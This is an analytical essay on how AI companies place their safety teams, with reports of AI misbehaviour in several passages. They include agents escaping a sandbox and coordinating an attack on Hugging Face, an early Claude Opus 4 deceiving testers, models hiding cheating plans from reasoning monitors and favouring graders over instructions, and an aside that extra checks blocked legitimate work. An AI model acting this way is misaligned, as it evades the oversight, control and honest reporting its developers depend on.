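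*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, by AI Datum Point, points out that Glaese reports to Chen, who reports to Altman. This put two managers between the head of safety systems and the chief executive, where there had been none a year earlier. Chen's reason was that faster training and shorter release cycles had increased the demands on safety work. AI Datum Point considers the chain of managers more important than the number of safety leaders who have left, because that chain ends with a research chief. But Glaese had run alignment, so the safety teams at least got a manager who knew part of their work well.

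The arrangement was less new than some reports implied. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes Glaese's post as new, but also counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Weng held the same title, vice president of research and safety, from August to November 2024. If that was the first time, OpenAI had undone the arrangement by May 2025, when Altman listed Safety Systems as his own responsibility.

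### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team changed leaders often. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it up in 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI gave Mądry another job in its research organisation, according to Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan managed daily work. Quiñonero Candela had left that role by spring 2025.

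In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the post was in Safety Systems, and the person hired would develop scenarios of how a model could cause harm, run evaluations and set risk thresholds. The job covered risks from cyberattacks to harms that nobody had yet seen. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic.

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over its responsibilities, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI called the change part of a "streamlining" process, according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining'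 process* (Dent, 2026). The change came a few weeks after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson told Constantin that the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and that all of them reported to "Saachi Jain, our head of safety". OpenAI gave the same statement to ETV Bharat for *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added the reply to the article on August 18.

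In both accounts, senior people divide the work by subject, but the accounts differ on whether those people are still a team. A group of specialists can be a team if they share a leader, a budget and a duty to combine their findings. OpenAI's statement names a shared leader, Jain, who also runs the rest of safety systems. It does not mention a head of preparedness, a post that OpenAI had described eight months earlier as running the whole programme. Constantin concluded that no single team had the whole picture any longer, while OpenAI's statement gives Jain responsibility for it.

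The subject leaders are also further from the top than the head of preparedness was. If the reporting lines of August 2025 still held that December, one manager stood between the head of preparedness and Altman. After July 2026, three managers, Jain, Glaese and Chen, stood between each subject leader and Altman. A leader who found that a model could help someone make a pathogen would have to persuade more people before Altman heard about it, unless OpenAI's release rules or an informal conversation brought it to him sooner.

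### Google moved responsibility staff in both directions

Google's central responsible innovation team reviewed new projects against the company's published AI principles. It belonged to global affairs, the division that also handles lobbying and public policy. In early 2024 Google split up the team of about 30. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that, according to a spokesperson, 90% of the staff had moved to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services, and the rest had stayed where they were. Trust and safety was also part of global affairs, so the roughly 27 people who moved stayed in the same division.

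That April, chief executive Sundar Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In the same message he concentrated model building in DeepMind, so the responsibility staff were following the work they were supposed to check. He also promised more testing in trust and safety, standard launch requirements for AI features and clearer accountability at every stage.

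Earlier in 2024, DeepMind had formed an AI safety and alignment organisation under Anca Dragan. One group in it studied the risks of AGI and tested for dangerous abilities, and another trained the current Gemini models to behave safely. DeepMind's responsibility staff worked alongside these researchers.

In late August 2026 Google announced that it would move part of this work out of DeepMind again. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who had reviewed the internal email, reported that DeepMind's AI responsibility unit of roughly 90 people would move to global affairs (Drecksler, 2026, *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*). The unit tests whether Google's models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES,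 2026) gives early September as the date and describes the move as part of a wider reorganisation. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who according to Google is also its chief AI architect, had taken over DeepMind only weeks earlier.

Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products. That explanation makes sense if trust and safety was still in global affairs in 2026, because the unit was joining colleagues who police the finished products. The move would also let it work on Search and Cloud, which DeepMind does not run.

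Staff told managers they expected to lose independence and see less of what the Gemini teams were building, and some were worried about spotting security threats in new models. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers refused, which suggests Google wanted to move the whole unit. Their requests also show they cared more about access than about keeping their team together.

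Leaving the laboratory whose models it tests made the unit formally more independent of the people it checks. Before the move, Kavukcuoglu could settle a dispute between the unit and the Gemini developers. Afterwards, the lowest manager they shared was Pichai. The complaint about independence is still understandable, because the unit's new division has to defend Google before governments and the public. A report that a Gemini model gives useful help with a nerve agent would be awkward for that division too, though for a different reason.

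Probably only some, if any, of the 90 people Google moved out of DeepMind were among those it had earlier moved in. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which retells the Journal's report, doesn't establish that the two groups overlap. The responsible innovation team went to trust and safety in 2024, so its members are unlikely to be among the 90 unless they changed jobs later. Some of the staff whom Pichai brought over from Google Research may be, but DeepMind already had responsibility staff, and weapons testing is a different specialism from the fairness work for which Google Research's teams were best known.

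### Anthropic

Anthropic's safety teams are in different parts of the company and have different leaders. Leike joined from OpenAI in May 2024, reporting to Jared Kaplan, to lead a new alignment team that became part of the company's alignment science work. Chris Olah, a co-founder, leads interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. In October 2024 Kaplan also became the officer responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, so one executive oversees research and much of the work of checking it.

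The frontier red team, under Logan Graham, tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and helping with biological weapons. By 2025 it belonged to the policy organisation of Jack Clark, another co-founder. It was there because it also has to tell governments and the public what it finds. In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into a new unit under Clark, the Anthropic Institute, along with the company's researchers on social and economic effects.

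The safeguards team's chain of managers is harder to establish because its work is tied to both product and research. In June 2026, Kaplan and Clark both reported to Daniela Amodei. Google's evaluators and model developers have no common manager below Pichai, who runs a company about sixty times the size of Anthropic.

Since its reorganisation in September 2026, Google, like Anthropic, has run weapons-related tests from a part of the company that deals with governments. Anthropic's red team developed there, while Google's evaluators had to leave colleagues they relied on.

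### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta disbanded two such groups in a little over a year. In September 2022 it closed its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in new products. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team, which had worked since 2019 on problems such as bias. Most members moved to the generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI and that the staff would still support this work across the company. But the people who had checked AI systems from outside now worked for the managers who built them, and Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran the product group, also had launch dates to meet.

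At Microsoft, a team called ethics and society helped product designers turn the company's principles into features. It had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left seven, and Microsoft laid them off in March 2023 as part of a cut of 10,000 jobs. The newsletter Platformer reported that an executive had told the team there was strong pressure from the top to get OpenAI's models to customers fast. Microsoft said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules and remained open. The headcount may well have grown, but the closure left the rule-writers without the colleagues who had specialised in applying the rules to designs.

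Little is on record about where xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has put its safety staff. Its risk management framework of August 2025 proposed "risk owners" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This divided responsibility by subject, much as OpenAI did a year later. In January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced many sexualised images of real people, CNN reported that three people had left the company's already small safety team. They included the head of product safety and the leader of a safety group in post-training, so at least some safety staff evidently worked close to the product and post-training teams. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, the following month, and these roles may no longer exist.

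### The moves along the five dimensions

| Move | Reporting line before | Reporting line after | Known or likely effect on budget, decision rights, access or pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft ethics and society, March 2023 | Separate team | Closed | Budget: the last seven posts |
| Meta Responsible AI, November 2023 | Separate team | Generative AI products; AI infrastructure | Access: closer to the builders |
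| Google Responsible AI teams, April 2024 | Google Research | Google DeepMind | Access: closer to the builders |
| OpenAI Superalignment, May 2024 | Own leaders within research | Spread through research | Budget: end of the team's claim on chips |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Various teams | None reported |
| OpenAI Mission Alignment, February 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Various teams | None reported |
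| Anthropic frontier red team, March 2026 | Policy organisation, under Jack Clark | Anthropic Institute, under Clark | None reported |
| OpenAI safety teams, July 2026 | Sam Altman | Mia Glaese, then Mark Chen | None reported |
| OpenAI preparedness, July 2026 | Head of preparedness | Subject leaders under Saachi Jain | None reported; OpenAI denies disbanding the team |
| Google responsibility unit, September 2026 | Google DeepMind | Global affairs | Access: staff expect less |

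Most moves that kept a group's work going brought the group closer to the people who build models or products. Google's 2026 move took a group further from them, and it is the only move where staff are known to have asked to stay. This is weak evidence that evaluators value being near the model, since people who dislike any reorganisation would have asked for the same thing.

People still argue about OpenAI's 20% pledge because it is the only public promise about a safety team's budget among these cases. Closing a team also quietly settles arguments over its budget. When its members join a larger group, the group's manager weighs their next request for chips against many others, so nobody has to refuse it outright.

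None of the announcements gave a safety team a new right to delay or block a release, or openly removed an existing one. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group kept its formal role while the people who supply its reports changed managers.

The record contains little about pay. The exception is OpenAI's advertisement for a head of preparedness, which offered $555,000 a year plus shares, according to Fortune (2025). Altman warned applicants that the job would be stressful. The high salary suggests that OpenAI took the post seriously when it advertised it.

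## The case for a safety staff with its own chain of command

Most of these reorganisations left safety staff working for someone who was also responsible for the next model or product. The case against that arrangement rests on only three premises about how pressure works, and does not assume that any company behaved badly.

A manager who controls evaluators' time, chips and promotions can influence what they find without ever discussing it. If an evaluator holds up a launch and then receives a poor review, that evaluator and their colleagues will conclude that delaying a launch can hurt their careers.

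A safety evaluation can become biased toward launch without anyone intending it. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten on average. Evaluators who make 20 attempts have about a 12% chance of seeing no success. If a head of research who is short of chips approves only ten attempts, that chance rises to about 35%. The budget decision was reasonable and the evaluators reported honestly, but the company is almost three times as likely to conclude that the model can't do the task. A safety report depends on dozens of such choices about tools, thresholds and wording. If people who want the launch make most of them, the errors will tend to favor launching.

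Pressure is also strongest just before a launch, and evaluators can't run their most informative tests until then because the model has to be nearly finished. A bad result early in a project changes a plan, but ten days before launch it means breaking a promise to customers and giving a competitor an opening.

If these premises hold, the people who check a model should not depend for work, money or promotion on those who gain from shipping it, so they need their own chain of command. A milder option is to guarantee evaluators a share of the company's chips but leave them under the head of research, though OpenAI's 20% pledge shows how easily leaders can reinterpret a guarantee. It is harder to say where the separate chain should end. If it ends at the chief executive, who gains from a launch as much as anyone, evaluators still depend on someone with a reason to ship.

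### Three lines of defence at an AI company

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, suggested how AI companies could divide responsibility for managing risks among three groups. He took the approach from banking and other industries that manage serious risks. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Line | Its work | Whom it answers to | Failures it should catch |
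|---|---|---|---|
| Research and product teams | Build the model and manage its risks day to day | Their own heads, then the chief executive | Faults in their own work, such as test answers that leaked into the training data |
| Risk and compliance staff | Set standards, advise the builders and challenge their judgements | A head of risk or a risk committee, then the chief executive | Risks that builders underrate or that no team owns, such as misuse that combines two products |
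| Internal audit | Checks whether the other two lines do what they are supposed to do | The board | Rules that exist only on paper, such as a required test that staff skipped |

Only the auditors are outside management, since the chief executive can still overrule the risk staff.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argued for the auditors in particular because dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning and go unnoticed, models spread quickly, and AI developers did not seem to follow the best practices of risk governance. Auditors would check whether the evaluators' tests could have found the danger, without repeating those tests, and whether the board has an accurate idea of the risk. Schuett also sees them as a contact for whistleblowers.

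He concedes that auditing slows work down, that it depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice, and that senior managers can capture it. Capture is the most serious problem because it brings back, at a higher level of management, the pressure that a separate chain of command is meant to remove. The auditing profession's standards offer some protection, since they call for the board to approve the appointment, pay and removal of the head of audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* adds two practical choices. A company must balance independence against secrecy when it decides whether to employ auditors or hire a firm, and it must audit often enough to keep up with new models without stopping work.

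OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is something like the middle line. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a spokesperson said in April 2025 that the company had put all its safety governance under the group, whose chair serves for one year. The spokesperson presented the rotation as a way to combine continuity with fresh views. But a chair with a one-year term will soon need another job in the company, perhaps under a manager whose model the chair has just criticised.

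### Testimony from people who left

Former employees are the main witnesses to pressure inside AI companies. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote on X that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time. He complained about computing power and described his team as "sailing against the wind". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do but did not address the complaint about computing power.

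Leike knew firsthand what his team had asked for, and Fortune's sources support his account. He soon joined a competitor, which is a reason for caution, but OpenAI could have answered such a specific complaint with figures and did not do so at the time. His account supports the premise about budgets. It also suggests that a powerful sponsor inside research is not enough, because Sutskever, then chief scientist, led the team with him.

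David Robinson, who left OpenAI around the start of October 2026, complained mainly about speed. He had spent three and a half years there, overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that releasing systems and then repairing them makes regular failures inevitable, and that they grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his description of a safety approach that starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

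A spokesperson replied that OpenAI pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. On September 28, five days before the essay appeared, the company had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, worked under the head of research, so safety staff inside research could evidently report bad news and have the company act on it. The cancellation is evidence against the claim that such staff are powerless. It is weaker evidence about borderline results, where the argument from pressure is strongest, and it came while OpenAI was under close scrutiny.

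Robinson considered the problem one of culture and did not propose a separate safety department to solve it. He wanted companies to use safety experts from other fields and expected stronger incentives to come from outside them. If he is right, giving the safety staff new managers would leave most of the problem in place. He had hired a public relations firm, so he clearly wanted the essay to have an effect, but that doesn't make his account of his own work less reliable.

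Other departures have less bearing on reporting lines. Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team in the late summer of 2026 because they feared the pace of AI development. Engels had enjoyed his work there, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). People who resign are likely to be the unhappiest, so their accounts can show that pressure exists but not how common it is. Some who stayed shared their worries. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that they made up 8–10% of the staff at frontier laboratories. The petition also concerned the speed of the industry rather than reporting lines.

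### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then walked him out. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his complaint that the only reason the company gave him, verbally and without details, was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

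Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied it. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three researchers said he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

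OpenAI's research leaders responded on October 9 in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that there was a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. The leaders did not explain the breach. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns and promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

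Neither side's account can settle the motive. OpenAI may have legal reasons to keep the details private, and Korbak can only infer why his managers acted. The company had also fired two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team, claims he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. The two rounds of dismissals are consistent with a pattern of retaliation, but also with a company enforcing its secrecy rules.

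The case for an independent chain of command holds whoever is right. Korbak had been warning managers in the same chain of command that dismissed him and decided what to disclose. Auditors who reported to the board could have read the file in confidence and judged whether it supported the stated reason. Without such auditors, the three wrote to OpenAI's board members and safety committees after losing their jobs.

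Their letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to support open discussion with safety researchers elsewhere. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed". As thezvi points out, OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it. The letter also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, a request that is easier to check.

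### Bengio's call to leave

On the day the researchers published their letter, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he used his own career as an example. For years he had told himself that catastrophic risks were remote, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He blames his own motivated reasoning, not pressure from a manager or a launch date. If he could mislead himself, giving safety staff a different boss will not be enough to protect them from doing the same.

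Bengio also argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. Shares are a further problem for any internal check because they tie safety staff's wealth to the company's value. Anthropic's stock market listing made many employees millionaires, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. A board may have the same financial interest. According to thezvi, a single special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, although an outside trust elects most of the directors.

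Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in the matter, because he is recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build safe AI. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. His advice suits researchers who can continue their work elsewhere, but it suits an insider like Korbak less well, because outside investigators need someone in the company who can explain the data. If everyone who puts safety first left, investigators would have to rely on employees who care less about safety.

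### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Embedded outside evaluators are meant to have an insider's access while working for another employer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed them in September 2026 and wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Privately, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5, according to sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. Ideas included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports.

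Under terms Anthropic announced on October 15, six employees of the outside evaluator METR received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the withheld information, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators have less independence. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval before it publishes.

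Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. But bank examiners get their authority from the law, whereas Anthropic chose METR and agreed on the terms with it.

METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they have given it model access and free usage, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. A company that disliked its findings would therefore have little financial hold over it, but could choose a different assessor next time.

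### METR's assessment of Anthropic and its redactions

METR's largest inside project so far began before those terms. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. On November 5 they reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). They very tentatively attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

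METR could publish its conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. Even the full evidence was hard to interpret, and METR's team disagreed about parts of it.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them because details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would give "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a serious safety argument, but also a convenient one for Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material it covers. McCandlish's own position adds to the difficulty. By November he was Anthropic's responsible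 scaling officer, the executive in charge of its safety framework, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. If he was also still its chief architect, the person in charge of the company's main internal check was also working on model training.

Redactions do not always matter this much. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could go rogue. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR said that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Secrecy is a greater obstacle when the evidence about risk is also what competitors would most like to know, such as the speed of research. October's narrower redaction rules have not yet been tested on evidence of that kind.

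In the investigation, METR read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". Part of the error may have been an honest mistake that insiders and outsiders shared, since METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The understatement therefore doesn't prove that internal authors shade their findings.

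### Box-ticking, and builders who stop caring

A separate safety staff can become a department that checks whether forms are complete, as its opponents expect, and the friction and capture that Schuett describes would make this more likely. Whether it happens depends largely on the task. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. In October METR reported that the same kind of exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also found new vulnerabilities. Testers can't substitute paperwork for results in these exercises, because an attack on a monitoring system either works or fails.

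A written review can also test the evidence in a report, not just check that it is included. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 included a staff survey on model use. METR (2026) examined the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk and that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Such a review needs people with enough research skill to challenge a report's reasoning, and AI companies would have to pay internal risk staff accordingly.

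The other worry is that builders will leave safety to the specialists. Schuett's model is meant to prevent this by keeping responsibility for risk with the research and product teams. The builders have to show that an AI model is safe enough, and the risk staff look for flaws in their case. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when it argued in a pilot report that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. Its Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed the argument, and so did METR, an outside organization, in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

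That only partly answers the worry, because builders who expect someone else to catch their mistakes may still look less hard for them. A company can reduce this temptation by making the team that built a model bear the delay whenever the checkers find a fault the team should have found. Banks have divided responsibility this way for years, with mixed results. Checkers who are separate from the builders may also lose access to the model and to the people who understand it best, and none of these rules would prevent that.

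## The case for putting safety staff inside model development

The main argument for keeping safety staff with the people who train models is that a separate department sees a model too late. By then its developers have made most of the choices that determine how it behaves, and undoing one of them means going back to training.

Mark Chen made a version of this argument in July 2026, when he put OpenAI's safety teams under a vice president of research. He wrote to staff that the company was training models faster and releasing them closer together, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement carried by PYMNTS, he said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

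Suppose, for illustration, that safety staff need a week to learn what the researchers changed in each new model. That handover takes up about 4% of the cycle if the company releases a model every six months, and about 17% if it releases one every six weeks. Staff who followed the training run from the start could skip most of it. But a short cycle also leaves managers less spare time, which gives them more reason to resent a finding that delays them by a week. The facts Chen cited therefore also support his opponents' case, and he was explaining a change that enlarged his own organisation.

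When Google moved its Responsible AI teams into DeepMind in April 2024, Pichai said he was changing how they worked "at crucial points in the development cycle". He expected a stronger feedback loop between models, products and users. But he had just sent other responsibility teams to trust and safety, so he evidently thought only some safety staff belonged next to the model builders.

Anthropic went further in its 2026 prospectus, where it called capability and safety mutually reinforcing. This is partly true, since customers will pay more for a model that reliably does what they ask, and a more capable model can help find faults in other models. If it were always true, separating the two kinds of work would make little sense. But companies write prospectuses for investors, who would like to hear that safety has no downsides. Sometimes it does, as when OpenAI's extra checks on Astra got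 in the way of legitimate work.

### Safety work that has to happen during training

Researchers on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team draw on their own work to argue for putting safety staff inside model development. The team is the laboratory's main group looking for technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that it now focuses "more on landing things in production", which means getting safety measures into the models Google ships.

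Rohin Shah told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that his safety team's bottleneck used to be working out the ideal approach, and is now getting obviously useful measures adopted inside a complicated organisation. A safety feature in Gemini has to fit hundreds of interacting constraints, and a change to one part can have unpredictable effects on others, so the team needs more software engineering, relative to machine-learning research, than it used to. An outsider with a good idea would not know which constraints it breaks, and would have trouble finding out.

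Shah also thinks company safety teams probably have the most influence on the technical steps developers take to make AI systems safe. He works on one of these teams, so he might be expected to think so. His point about engineering is more persuasive, because researchers don't usually play down the importance of new ideas.

Training can also destroy evidence that safety staff will need later. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of cheating. Shah and Farquhar list norms for handling this reasoning among the highlights of their team's work. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that if trainers penalise a model for writing down its plans to cheat, it can learn to hide the plans and keep cheating. The person who designs the rewards may therefore determine, without realising it, whether monitors will be useful at launch.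 An evaluator who receives the finished model cannot recover the lost evidence, but a safety researcher on the same team as the designer can object while the reward is still a proposal.

Saved versions from partway through training are also useful because they show when a problem began. In joint work with OpenAI, the evaluation company Apollo Research found that models can increasingly favour whatever pleases their graders as reinforcement learning goes on, even over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Someone who tests only the final version can measure how strong this tendency is, but can't tell when it started or which change in training made it worse.

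Researchers may also trust safety staff more when they work together. A researcher is plausibly more likely to act on a warning from the colleague who fixed a bug in last month's training run than on a request from another department, but most of the evidence for this comes from people who chose to work inside the companies. Apollo Research's view deserves more weight here because its business depends on outside evaluation. In a discussion of how outsiders could assess training runs, it conceded that developers have far more context and expertise on their own runs than third parties can feasibly build up. It added that detecting scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, takes additional skills that outside evaluators can pool and use at several companies.

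### A missing dataset in Claude Opus 4

In 2025, early access to a model led Anthropic to change it. Staff tested early versions of Claude Opus 4 during fine-tuning and found them far too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text a business uses to set up a model. With the wrong system prompt, the model would help plan terrorist attacks. The staff had accidentally left a dataset out of the training. After they restored it, Anthropic reported in the model's system card, its public account of the tests, that the problem was largely gone.

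Apollo Research, an outside group, tested an early version of the same model and found so much deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Apollo could observe the deception, but it could hardly have discovered that a dataset was missing, because only Anthropic's staff knew what the training was supposed to include. They also knew where to look when an early version began to repeat details from a fictional scenario, and they traced these to transcripts of Anthropic's own published experiments on deceptive behaviour, which had ended up in the pre-training data.

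This is Anthropic's own account, and a company has a strong incentive to say it caught a fault in time. But publishing the account also meant admitting to a careless mistake, which makes it easier to believe.

### Outsiders who came too late

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, as Blueprint for Free Speech summarised it, 1,200 agents that could not complete a task built their own message board. Some escaped from a test environment without internet access and posted the method on the board, and about 700 agents then joined a coordinated attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many such risks also depend on a company's procedures, including whether its monitors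 cover every use of a model, which an evaluator can't learn about by questioning the model.

The outside investigators arrived after the damage had been done. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

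However, OpenAI's own safety staff had much better access and did not prevent the breach either. Early access helps a company notice a problem only if someone looks in the right place.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, documents that outside testers usually get a model shortly before launch. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. The British government's AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, seven days before launch. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. All of these periods are shorter than the three weeks that retraining took in the invented water-plant example.

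A company can fix much of this without reorganising its teams. OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5 secure access to early versions. The British institute, UK AISI, has suggested testing at intervals across a model's whole life. Evaluators would test a model whenever it beat the previous best on general benchmarks during training. After release, they would test it again if its developer added something significant, such as web search, or if progress elsewhere gave users new ways to draw out its abilities. The evaluators would not need to report to the head of research, but the developer would have to tell them when a training run passed a threshold.

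### Guaranteeing access without a shared manager

The 2026 move of Google's responsibility unit from DeepMind to global affairs is an obvious test of whether safety staff need to work inside model development. The unit's staff feared that from outside they would no longer know which research questions to ask. Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes. The denial may well have been sincere, but a general assurance doesn't help an evaluator who has waited ten days for a training log.

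OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors better show what written guarantees can do. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for six weeks of work starting in early December 2026. Its staff may examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning, selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training runs. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted report.

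These protections are useful, and many employees have nothing like them. But Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it may not publish results on models that OpenAI keeps internal.

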